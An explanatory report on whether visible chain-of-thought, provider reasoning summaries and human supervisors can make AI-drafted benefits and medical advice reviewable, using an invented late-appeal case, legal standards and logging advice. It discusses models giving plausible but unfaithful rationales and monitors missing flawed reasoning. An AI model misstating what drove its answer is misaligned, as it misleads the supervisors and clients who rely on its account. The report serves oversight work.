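# Using Chain-of-Thought Reasoning and Human Supervisors to Make AI Advice Reviewable

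## What visible reasoning and human supervision are meant to add to AI advice

High-stakes guidance is advice that can seriously affect a person's health, money, legal position or safety, such as advice on whether to see a doctor about a symptom or challenge a decision that stops a benefit. Services that give such advice now use language models to draft their replies, and a wrong reply can do harm before anyone notices. Many people expect two safeguards to limit that risk. The first is visible reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps that somebody can read. The second is a supervisor, a qualified person with authority to approve, change or stop the AI's advice. Together they are meant to make the advice reviewable, which means that the service records and presents it so that a competent person can check it for errors and correct it.

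The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, as Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) note in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*. They add that when automated checks flag a possible failure, someone still has to review it.

An invented advice service uses a language model to draft 1,000 replies a week for debt and benefits advisers. Of those drafts, 100 contain errors that matter, and nobody knows in advance which ones. One of them concerns a client whose benefit the authorities stopped in a letter dated 3 March. She writes to the service on 20 April, mentions that she spent most of March in hospital, and asks what she can do. Under the rules of this invented scheme, a claimant has one month to appeal, but the tribunal can accept a late appeal if the claimant has a good reason. The draft tells her that the deadline has passed and she cannot appeal.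 If an adviser sends it, she will probably drop a case she was entitled to bring.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each token it knows (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, repeating this a few hundred times for a 200-word reply. In *Critique of impure reason*, a review of language models in medicine, Sim and Chen (2025) explain that these models are harder to interpret than older machine-learning systems, which people already called black boxes, because they have so many parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). The model can produce the words "you cannot appeal" without looking up a rule on appeals and applying it.

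Chain-of-thought is intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. It can change the answer because each new token depends on the text so far, including those steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard demonstration, in which a model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a sample question with only its answer, the model answered 27. When the sample answer also showed its working, the model wrote that 23 less 20 is 3 and 3 plus 6 is 9, and answered 9.

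The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits Nye and colleagues with "scratchpads", intermediate computations that they had models write out, mainly for tasks involving programs. Wei and colleagues later had models write their steps in ordinary language, and reported gains in arithmetic, commonsense questions and symbolic puzzles such as joining the last letters of two words. They did this without retraining the models, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. With eight such examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model set a new best score on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. The gain appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and did worse than when they wrote none.

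Two of their control experiments help explain why chain-of-thought prompting works. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning steps, which gave it extra tokens with no content. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither did much better than ordinary prompting. An explanation written after an answer cannot have helped produce it, so a reviewer needs to know which the model wrote first.

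*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that researchers soon found a simpler prompt, such as "Let's think step by step", was enough. Developers then began training models to produce the steps. Sim and Chen describe "large reasoning models", of which OpenAI's o1 series was an early example, as language models that developers train to write an extended chain-of-thought before they answer. Users of such a model no longer have to ask for the steps. Training often starts with worked examples of reasoning and continues with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights towards outputs that earn a higher score. In Sim and Chen's version, the score comes from a second model that predicts which outputs people would prefer. That score does not, by itself, test whether the steps describe how the model reached its answer.

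Wei and colleagues thought chain-of-thought could do more than improve accuracy. They called it an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, where a reader might find the point at which the reasoning went wrong, though they granted that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They also read 100 chains from another Google model, LaMDA. Of 50 that ended in a right answer, 48 were sound throughout and two had reached it by luck. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% contained a small slip, such as an arithmetic mistake or a missing step, and the other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. For maths problems, then, a careful reader could find the fault in the written steps. People now hope the same will be true of advice on benefits or medicine, where a missing step is much harder to notice than a wrong sum.

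### Four things that people call "the reasoning"

A supervisor who asks to see the reasoning behind the appeal draft could receive several different things. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by their distance from the model's own calculation, and the table follows that order. The entries for the appeal draft are invented.

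| Name | What it is | In the appeal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | The calculation inside the model that yields each token | Numbers that nobody at the service can read |
| Raw trace | The chain-of-thought exactly as the model generated it | Letter dated 3 March; one month ends 3 April; client wrote on 20 April; late appeals may exist, unsure; out of time; cannot appeal |
| Reasoning summary | A shortened or filtered version of the raw trace, which a provider returns in its place | Compared the date of the letter with the one-month limit and found the appeal out of time |
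| Written rationale | An explanation that the model writes for a reader on request, as part of its answer or after it | "You have one month to appeal a decision. In your case that month ended on 3 April." |

The raw trace for the appeal draft contains five words of doubt about late appeals. The summary omits them, and the written rationale presents the matter as settled. Li and colleagues warn that a provider that condenses a trace may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may add coherence that the original lacked. They also warn that an explanation for users may be written more for clarity or persuasion than for fidelity. They argue this but do not measure it, since their experiments cover only internal computation and raw traces. Still, the few words missing from the appeal draft's summary were the best clue a supervisor could have had.

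Some researchers also mistake written reasoning for evidence that a model is interpretable. Li and colleagues cite a survey by Barez and colleagues in which roughly a quarter of the papers on chain-of-thought did this. The share was higher in medicine and other high-stakes fields.

### Faithful, plausible, monitorable

Stated reasoning is faithful when it reflects the factors that produced the answer. Suppose the adviser who passed on the client's message had added, "I think she's out of time," and that without this remark the model would have drafted a different reply that mentions late appeals. The remark then helped produce the original answer, so a trace that discusses only dates is not faithful. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) measures faithfulness by changing parts of the input and comparing what changed the answer with what the explanation implies changed it. On medical questions,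 it found misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answer. Faithful reasoning can still be incorrect, since a trace can accurately report that the answer came from a misreading of the law.

Researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process, so they use indirect tests to judge whether a reasoning trace is faithful to it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

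Reasoning is plausible when it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that it may convince even when the model was wrong. The written rationale in the table, for example, has the right dates and reads like something a competent adviser would say, but it would read just as well if the adviser's stray remark had determined the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes a trend towards more plausible but possibly less faithful explanations to the demand for user-friendly interfaces.

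Monitorability is how well a given reviewer, human or machine, can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from the evidence available. For example, a benefits specialist who sees the client's message alongside the draft advice can probably detect that the draft overlooks a right of appeal, but a debt adviser who sees only the draft probably cannot. Calling a model monitorable therefore makes sense only if we specify the reviewer, the property and the evidence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the term a little more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

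Li and colleagues add the useful condition that the reviewer must do better than some baseline on cases that nobody used to prepare the review. In the invented service, for example, a supervisor who approved every draft unread would be right 900 times in 1,000. That 90% accuracy would sound respectable, but she would have caught none of the 100 faulty drafts.

### The five links between recorded reasoning and a corrected reply

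Sim and Chen want clinicians to see a model's reasoning so that they can expose logical fallacies and resolve disagreements between the model's suggestion and an expert's. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) hope to catch an intent to misbehave in the written reasoning before the model acts on it. They recommend using such monitoring alongside other safety methods because it will miss some misbehaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes readable reasoning in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) as a fragile way around the opacity of AI models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's tests of new models that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are already weakening.

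For an advice service the expected benefit depends on five links:

1. The service records the reasoning.
2. The recorded reasoning reflects what drove the answer.
3. The supervisor reads and understands it.
4. The supervisor spots the error.
5. The supervisor can change the outcome.

When all five hold, the appeal draft does no harm. The supervisor finds the unresolved doubt about late appeals in the raw trace, remembers that the client's message mentioned a hospital stay, and rewrites the reply to explain how to ask for more time.

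If the service stores only the finished reply, the supervisor sees a confident sentence about a deadline, with no recorded doubt to follow up. A stored trace can also mislead her if it is unfaithful, for example if the adviser's remark influenced the answer but the trace mentions only dates. She then checks the dates, finds them right and approves the draft. Even if she catches this error, she has no way of knowing that similar remarks are distorting other drafts.

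Even a faithful trace will not keep a wrong answer from reaching the client unless the supervisor reads it, understands it, notices the error and can still correct it. On a busy afternoon, she may skim two pages of working for each of forty drafts, or she may not understand some of the terms. She may read every word and still miss the error, perhaps because she too believes that the one-month limit is absolute. Or she may notice the error but be unable to correct it, because the system has already sent the reply or because she can only add a note to the file.

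Reviewers can miss an error even when they have all the material needed to find it. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models some computer code, another model's analysis of the code's security flaws, that model's final answer and the reference answer. Across analyses from three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. In one case it unanimously accepted a coherent account of how certain characters would make the program overflow its memory. The mechanism was impossible, and human experts rejected the account. This result covers one set of models on one task, and Li and colleagues expect that stronger reviewers may do better. But the jury already had the material it needed, so better traces would not have solved the problem.

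A supervisor can also catch an error without any help from the reasoning. A specialist who knows the rule on late appeals needs only the client's message and the draft. In another experiment, Li and colleagues told a model that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, then had a second model identify the cases where this had swayed the result. The second model got all 22 right when it could see the trace, the final answer and the correct answer. A simple rule that looked only at the final answer also got all 22 right, so the experiment doesn't show that the trace helped. Visible reasoning does seem to help elsewhere. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in practical settings, monitors of AI agents did better when they could read the chain-of-thought than when they saw only actions. A service needs to compare review with and without visible reasoning before it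 can credit the reasoning with catching an error.

Where the supervisor does depend on the reasoning, the success rates of the links multiply. Suppose *p*₁ is the share of wrong drafts for which the service records the reasoning, *p*₂ is the share of those in which the record is faithful, and so on, with each figure counting only the drafts that got through the earlier links. The supervisor then corrects *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ of the wrong drafts by this route. If each link holds nine times in ten, the product is 0.59, so in the invented service 59 of the 100 wrong replies each week are corrected and 41 go through. Strong links cannot make up for a weak one. If supervisors properly read the reasoning for only three wrong drafts in ten, this route misses at least 70 errors a week, even with perfect records, perfect faithfulness and full authority to intervene.

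## Deciding what a reviewer must be able to establish

A supervisor can check one draft for several purposes, and each calls for different evidence. A service should therefore settle what its reviewers must be able to find out before it decides what to record. For a reply such as the appeal draft, there are four questions:

1. Is the advice right?
2. Did it rest on the right facts and rules?
3. Would an irrelevant fact have changed it?
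4. Who decided, and can the client contest the result?

### How far the stated reasoning can answer them

Whether the advice is right depends on the client's circumstances and the rules of the scheme. A specialist can check the appeal draft against both without reading any reasoning. The raw trace may save her time because it mentions the doubt about late appeals, but it leaves out the hospital stay, so she still needs the client's message to work out what the reply should have said.

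The facts and rules behind a reply matter even when the advice is correct. Suppose the model correctly tells another client that he is in time to appeal, but relies on a repealed rule that happens to give the same result as the current one. That reply does no harm, but the next client, whose dates are different, gets wrong advice. If the stated reasoning names the rule, the supervisor can compare it with the current rulebook. But she cannot tell from the text alone whether the model used that rule.

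Stated reasoning is least useful for finding out whether an irrelevant fact changed the advice. The appeal draft's trace could look the same whether or not the adviser's remark about the deadline had swayed the answer. Staff have to run the request several times with the remark and several times without it, since the wording may vary between runs, and then compare the replies. Somebody also has to make the legal and ethical judgement about which facts should make no difference. A client's nationality may affect whether she qualifies for a benefit, but it should not affect how the model counts the days to a deadline.

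The model's text can't show who decided on the advice, or whether the adviser read the draft, changed it or sent it untouched, so the service has to log the draft, the final reply, and who approved it and when. The client needs to know that an AI drafted the reply and whom she can ask to review it. She can contest both the authority's decision to stop her benefit and the service's advice about it, but she won't contest the decision if she accepts the advice.

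### Justification and explanation

A reviewer can read a piece of reasoning as a justification (an argument that the advice is right) or as an explanation (an account of what made the model produce the advice). Even if the words are identical, the reviewer has to check them against different things.

A supervisor can use unfaithful reasoning because she checks a justification against the facts and the rules, just as a reader can check a proof without knowing how the mathematician came to believe the theorem. Suppose the adviser's remark did determine the appeal draft and the steps about dates played no part. A supervisor who reads those steps as an argument will still notice that "out of time" does not imply "cannot appeal", because the tribunal can accept late appeals. She corrects the reply, and the client is not harmed.

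The manager of the service instead wants to know why the system made this mistake and whether it will make it again. If she relies on the trace, she will conclude that the model has a weak grasp of the rule on late appeals and add the rule to its instructions. But the model would have mentioned late appeals without the remark, so a weak grasp of the rule did not cause the mistake. Her change will not stop drafts from echoing what advisers say. The unfaithful trace is worthless as an explanation, and she would do better without it, because she might then look elsewhere for the cause.

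When a question has one right answer that a specialist can look up, services need little more than a justification and can mostly stop worrying about faithfulness. The main risk is omission, since an argument can leave out the fact that defeats it even when every step is correct. A supervisor can guard against this by reading the client's file as well as the reasoning.

Much advice, however, involves a choice between defensible options. A debt adviser might reasonably recommend either a repayment plan or insolvency to the same client, and a model could write a sound case for each. If the client's postcode tips the model towards insolvency, a supervisor who checks each reply on its merits will approve every reply. To find the bias, the service has to compare many cases, or rerun the same case with a different postcode. For this kind of advice, the service needs evidence of what drives the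 model's choices as well as a good justification.

### Legal standards for the reasoning

Regulators and courts have faced versions of this problem, and their standards differ in whether they require a justification or an explanation. Most of these standards would not bind the invented service, which neither treats patients nor makes official decisions, but it could measure its own review against them.

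In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions can count as a medical device. Congress has exempted software that meets four conditions, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), the current non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets them. One condition is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The agency recommends telling her in plain language what information the software needs, how its developers built it, what data they used and how well it did in validation studies. It also recommends that the output flag what is unknown about the patient, such as missing test results.

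A reviewer would use most of this to check a justification. A chain-of-thought could supply only part of it, such as the steps that apply to this patient and any doubts about her data. The validation results have to come from people who tested the software.

The FDA adds that it is useful for a professional to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a clinical guideline. In a conventional program, that matching produces the recommendation, so displaying it shows both why the recommendation is justified and how the program reached it. A language model can describe a match that played no part in producing its answer. A developer who uses a chain-of-thought to meet the FDA's recommendation may therefore give clinicians an explanation that resembles the conventional display but lacks its link to the result.

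A reviewer also needs time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have that time. It also expects urgency to increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A supervisor with forty drafts to clear in an afternoon is just as unlikely to have time to review the basis of each one.

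EU data protection law requires a true account of how an automated decision was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received indicated that her credit was very good, but the actual assessment had treated her as not creditworthy.

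The Court held that a person subject to a solely automated decision has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. The agency therefore had to explain how it actually reached its result. A plausible account of a different process would not meet this standard, so a language model's unfaithful rationale should not meet it either.

Handing over everything would not be enough either. The Court ruled out both a complex formula and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A long raw trace would probably fail for the same reason, even if it were faithful. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. An organisation can work that out by testing the system on altered data, without relying on the model's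 explanation.

The Austrian court also worried that the customer could not tell whether an explanation was true. Its expert proposed that the agency disclose the scores the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could compare them. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that claims it must withhold information to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy has to show that information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests case by case and decides how much the customer may see. Someone with more access than the customer may therefore have to check the explanation on her behalf.

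Under US federal law, courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious. In formal adjudications, they also require substantial evidence, so officials must show how they reached their decisions. In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping derives three requirements from these rules for any AI tool that an agency uses. First, its decisions must fit the evidence and be at least as unbiased as a person's. Second, its explanations must be detailed enough for another person or model to reproduce the result, at least in theory. Third, those explanations must match the process that the model actually followed. Ping bases the third requirement on *Chenery I*, a Supreme Court ruling that generally bars agencies from defending a decision with reasons they supply afterwards.

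Ping doubts that chain-of-thought prompting can meet these demands. In the studies Ping reviews, the prompting made models vulnerable to confirmation bias, and some models began on a sound line of reasoning but switched at the last minute. Models also struggled to choose between several logically valid lines of reasoning, which are common in complex official decisions. Prompting for steps did reduce hallucinations (false or irrelevant statements), but it made the remaining ones harder to detect because the model's internal confidence rose with each step. Ping thinks the greatest risk is that people who already trust automated systems too much will receive a convincing explanation that has little to do with the real reason for the advice.

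These findings concern models that users prompted to show their steps, and may not all apply to models that developers have since trained to reason. The demand for fidelity still applies, though it seems to go further than *Chenery I*, which Ping describes as mainly about timing. An official can give her reasons on the day of the decision and still leave out what really persuaded her. Likewise, a chain-of-thought that comes before the answer would pass a test of timing but could still be unfaithful. A rationale that the service requests a week later, after the client complains, would fail that test however good its arguments were.

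### Records of the whole process

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model would leave out much that a reviewer needs. Suppose the service's intake form had cut off the end of the client's message, and the model never received the part about the hospital. The trace could report every influence on the answer without showing that part of the message was missing.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) borrows from English administrative law, in which judges treat a decision as a process that starts before anyone decides and includes the decision's effects. The paper argues that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose people use it for or in mistaken assumptions about how it works. It therefore recommends that organisations keep records from the commissioning of a system through its design, training and testing to individual decisions and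 any later investigation. Its framework also covers systems that only give information to a human decision-maker, so it suits AI-drafted advice better than rules limited to fully automated decisions.

Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as a relationship between someone who gives an account and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a professional body, that can discuss it and impose consequences. They do not want organisations to record everything and show it to everyone, because each forum needs different information, and too much of it, or the wrong kind, can hide a problem as effectively as secrecy, whether or not anyone intends that. Gaps in the records can also be unintentional. For example, staff may fail to record how they chose or configured a system because it does not occur to them that anyone will ask. The case for the framework rests on legal and organisational argument,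 so it remains an open question how many more errors a supervisor would catch with such records.

The EU's AI Act addresses part of this wider process. Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Article 86 gives people affected by such systems a right to an explanation. Under the wording in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

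Article 86 can apply to decisions that are not solely automated, so an organisation cannot avoid it just by having an employee sign off on the output. To describe the system's role under Article 86, the organisation needs to know whether its employee weighed the output or merely approved it, which a chain-of-thought does not record.

The "main elements of the decision" are harder to interpret, because a list of sound grounds might fit those words even if the grounds didn't influence the AI's output. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues for a demanding reading, in which the explanation should enable people to recognise a violation of their rights and challenge the decision. This would include telling them what specific data the decision-maker used. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigns on behalf of consumers, and courts may settle on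 a narrower reading.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national governance arrangements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the requirements for systems listed in Annex III have moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Article 14 is among the postponed requirements, but organisations should not assume that Article 86, a right for affected people, was postponed too.

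### The comparison with human officials

Human officials also give reasons after the fact. A benefits officer may decide on instinct, then look for a rule that supports the result and write a letter as if she had reasoned from it. Tribunals routinely review such letters without insisting on a faithful record of her thoughts. If society accepts this from officials, it may seem unfair to demand more of a language model.

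The objection is sound for justifications. A tribunal can check the officer's letter against the law and the evidence regardless of what she was thinking, and a supervisor can check a model's reasoning in the same way. Rejecting a correct and well-supported reply only because the model may have reached it another way would hold the model to a standard that few officials could meet.

The objection is weaker when someone wants to know why a decision was made, because institutions do not just take officials' word for that. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, uses the term "Humphreys opacity" for cases where the person responsible cannot follow, in time, the steps from an input to a useful output. Bureaucracies produce this kind of opacity too. He argues that governments have learned to manage it over the past few centuries by recruiting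 specialists and building institutions to monitor and audit the work. An organisation that adds a language model to such a process may remove steps that people could previously inspect. The model's reports about itself cannot replace those steps, because it too lacks insight into its own workings.

That last point is a weaker distinction between models and people than it may seem, because officials also lack full insight into their own motives. Schliesser's argument about the checks on officials is stronger. If a service has a model draft advice in place of an adviser, it needs new checks to replace the old ones, and reading the model's stated reasoning is a poor substitute for an audit.

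A manager can question an adviser about a reply, ask what information she had, and discipline her if she lied. A model asked the same questions generates more text, which may be no more faithful than what it wrote first. The invented service also uses one model for all 1,000 drafts, whereas ten advisers would have different habits. If the model gives too much weight to advisers' passing remarks, that fault can affect every case that includes one.

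The model is easier to investigate than an officer in one respect, because it can consider a case again with no memory of the first time. A service can change one fact and rerun the case as often as it likes, provided it has kept the original request and can still run the same version of the model.

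## Recording the reasoning behind each piece of advice

A service can rerun a disputed case, or check the reasoning behind it, only if it recorded enough when the model wrote the draft. How much reasoning it can record depends mainly on whose model it uses. With an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, the service can run the model on its own computers and keep the raw reasoning trace. A closed model runs on its provider's servers, and customers use it through an API, a connection between their software and the provider's. The main closed providers give the service a summary of the reasoning at best.

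### What the providers disclose

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys what the main providers offered, using copies of their documentation from 22 May 2026. Two of its three entries on reasoning do not match the providers' own pages.

| Provider | Ansari's entry | The provider's own documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raw trace, summary or nothing, as the customer chooses | Summary or nothing; newer models return nothing by default |
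| OpenAI | Summary only | Summary if the customer asks for it |
| Google | Full reasoning in a web console, but only an encrypted signature through the API | Summary through the API if the customer asks for it; unclear what the console shows |

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, states that no display setting returns the raw trace. Developers can get only a summary, which a different model writes. Ansari's entry would have been right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* states that this older model returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. A service that relied on raw traces for review would have lost them by upgrading to Claude 4.

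Ansari's entry for OpenAI is correct. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* adds that customers may have to verify their organisation before getting summaries from the company's latest models. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for withholding the rest of the reasoning. The company's open-weight gpt-oss models do produce a readable raw trace, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass it on to other software.

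Google's *Gemini thinking* says that the API offers summaries of the model's reasoning. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says in one place that the console shows the "full thinking process" and in another that it shows a "summarized thought process". The console is a web page where people try out prompts by hand, so it would be little use to a service with 1,000 drafts a week.

A service that asks for a summary may not receive one. Google warns that a simple request may produce none. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, apparently from the company, confirms that two models sometimes left summaries out, particularly when developers gave them tools such as a search function. A user, JD42, reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that one summary setting had stopped working. So the service's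 software should check that a summary has arrived before it files the record.

All three companies also return the reasoning in encrypted form, so that the customer's software can send it back and the model can continue where it stopped. Anthropic describes this as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The service can store the copy but can't read it. Ansari notes that such signatures also don't let a third party verify where the reasoning came from.

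### What a summary removes and adds

A summary can remove much of what the raw trace contains. In the appeal case, the missing words about late appeals were both a hedge and an option the model failed to pursue. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summariser could reasonably leave out a possibility that played no part in the answer. A summary can also omit backtracking. If the model had first put the deadline at 3 May and then corrected it to 3 April, a summary with only the right date would hide a sign that the model has trouble with dates.

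A summary can also make the reasoning look more orderly than it was. Google Cloud publishes a sample summary for a simple quadratic equation. Under the heading "My Thought Process for Solving the Quadratic Equation", it describes a gut feeling in favour of factoring, then three further checks that each confirm the result. Readers can't tell whether the raw trace followed that order or the summariser added it, because Google doesn't publish the trace.

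The token count gives a rough idea of how much reasoning a summary leaves out. In a sample response from OpenAI, 1,024 of the model's 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. A three-sentence summary would omit most of that, though the count doesn't show whether the omitted part was repetition or an important doubt.

The model that did the reasoning also writes the rationale, and in Anthropic's system that model never receives the summary. The rationale can therefore mention a doubt that the summary omits. But an instruction to write clearly for a client may lead the model to leave the doubt out.

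### Choosing what to keep

The raw trace preserves the most evidence. Its main drawback is length, though relying on it also limits the service to models that reveal it. OpenAI says the reasoning for a single response can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and 20,000 tokens is roughly 15,000 words. Nobody can read that much for each of forty drafts in an afternoon. Software could search the traces for words such as "unsure" and show the supervisor those lines, but it would miss doubts phrased differently.

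Raw traces also create a privacy problem. The client's file already mentions her hospital stay, but a trace might add a guess that the stay was psychiatric, even though she never said so and the reply doesn't mention it. The service would then hold a sensitive and possibly false statement about her. It should limit who can open the traces and delete them when it deletes the rest of the file.

A provider's summary is shorter and easier to read, and it lets the service use closed models. But it still repeats personal details, and the service can't compare it with the trace to see what is missing. The provider can also change how it writes summaries, as Anthropic warned customers in its *extended thinking* documentation in 2025. If summaries contain fewer doubts than last year, a manager can't tell whether the model has become more certain or the summariser is leaving more out.

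The service could instead require a structured written rationale that links each claim to a source passage. This works with open and closed models alike and gives the supervisor something short to check. For the appeal draft, it might contain three claims:

1. "You have one month to appeal." Source: appeals guide, section 4.1.
2. "Your month ended on 3 April." Source: decision letter of 3 March; appeals guide, section 4.1.
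3. "You cannot appeal." Source: appeals guide, section 4.1.

A supervisor who follows the third link can see the mistake. Section 4.1 sets the time limit but doesn't rule out a late appeal, so it doesn't support the claim. If the model had left the source blank, software could have flagged the claim before she opened the draft.

The links have limits, because the model generates them too. Ansari notes that no provider in the survey offers citations that are independently verified or tamper-evident. Software can check that section 4.1 exists and contains any words the model quotes from it, but a person still has to judge whether it supports the claim. Even perfect links do not ensure that a rationale is faithful or includes every claim it should.

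Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, tries to reduce omissions by splitting the work into steps with required fields. When the model classifies a case, it must cite specific evidence and list the alternatives, and when it investigates a question, it must list missing evidence. The missing-evidence field would have given the model a place to record its doubt about late appeals, though the model might still have omitted it.

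Seck tested the system on 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to approve treatment. By Seck's count, it got ten right, while two simpler designs got six and five. It also referred its errors to a person, whereas the simpler designs let five or six wrong decisions through without warning. The sample is very small, and Seck both built and tested the system. The abstract describes two cases the system got wrong, which doesn't fit a score of ten out of 11. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the compulsory fields from that of the system's other features.

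For the invented service, the structured rationale is the best basis for everyday review because a supervisor can check it against the sources in a few minutes. The service should also store the raw trace, or the summary if it can't get the trace, for investigating errors. It should ask the model for the grounds for its advice rather than ask it to repeat its thoughts, because Anthropic warns that several of its newer models may refuse to give their internal reasoning in the reply.

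### Why running the model again does not recover the reasoning

If a service saves storage by keeping only the request, running it again after a complaint would produce new reasoning. The software usually picks tokens with some randomness, and one different word near the start can change the reasoning that follows. If a rerun had a 99.9% chance of matching the original at each token, it would reproduce a 1,000-token trace exactly only 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token trace about once in 22,000 attempts.

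Developers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Seck sets it to zero for the step that classifies a case, to make the result easier to reproduce. Anthropic's customers can't do this on its newer models, which accept only the default temperature. Even at zero, small numerical differences between runs can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the software picks.

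The model or the rulebook may also have changed by the time the client complains. Providers of closed models retire old ones, usually with notice, and an updated rulebook may give the model different passages to work from. An open-weight model is safer because the service can keep a copy of the weights. Even if a rerun gives the same advice, the model may have reasoned differently the first time. The service therefore needs a record made at the time to show what the model wrote on 20 April, although reruns can show how the system tends to behave.

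### What to log

To reconstruct a case, the service needs the input, the retrieved documents, the model version and settings, the tool calls, the reasoning, the draft, and the supervisor's edits and reasons. It should store the input exactly as the model received it, including any truncated messages and the service's standing instructions. It should also keep the text of each retrieved passage, since a link may later lead to a newer edition.

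The entry for reasoning should state whether the text is a raw trace or a summary. If there is no text, the entry should record whether the model did not reason, the provider withheld the summary, or the service failed to request it. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026), a research prototype for assessing credit risk, keeps the model's prediction, its explanation and the retrieved policy text as separate pieces of evidence. An advice service needs the same separation so that nobody mistakes the model's paraphrase of a rule for the rule itself.

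The service can't count on the provider to keep these records. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its own for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. A client who complains after four months would be too late for either. The service should also protect its log from later changes. Seck uses a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. This can reveal tampering, but it can't show that the reasoning was faithful.

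The record below is invented. It assumes that the service runs an open-weight model and that the adviser added her remark about the deadline.

| Item | Entry for the appeal case |
|---|---|
| Input | Client's full message of 20 April, including her hospital stay in March; decision letter of 3 March; adviser's note, "I think she's out of time"; standing instructions, version 7 |
| Model and settings | Exact name and version of the weights; medium reasoning effort; temperature 0.7 |
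| Tool calls | One search of the appeals guide for "deadline to appeal stopped benefit"; one result |
| Retrieved documents | Appeals guide, February edition, full text of section 4.1 on the one-month limit |
| Reasoning (raw trace) | Letter dated 3 March; one month ends 3 April; client wrote on 20 April; late appeals may exist, unsure; out of time; cannot appeal |
| Written rationale | The three claims above, with their sources |
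| Draft | "The deadline has passed, so you cannot appeal." 20 April, 15:02 |
| Supervisor's edits | Deleted "so you cannot appeal"; added that the tribunal can accept a late appeal for a good reason, that her hospital stay may count as one, and how to apply |
| Supervisor's reasons | Legal error: draft ignores late appeals (section 4.2) and the hospital stay |
| Approval | Supervisor's name; 21 April, 10:40; full text of the reply as sent |

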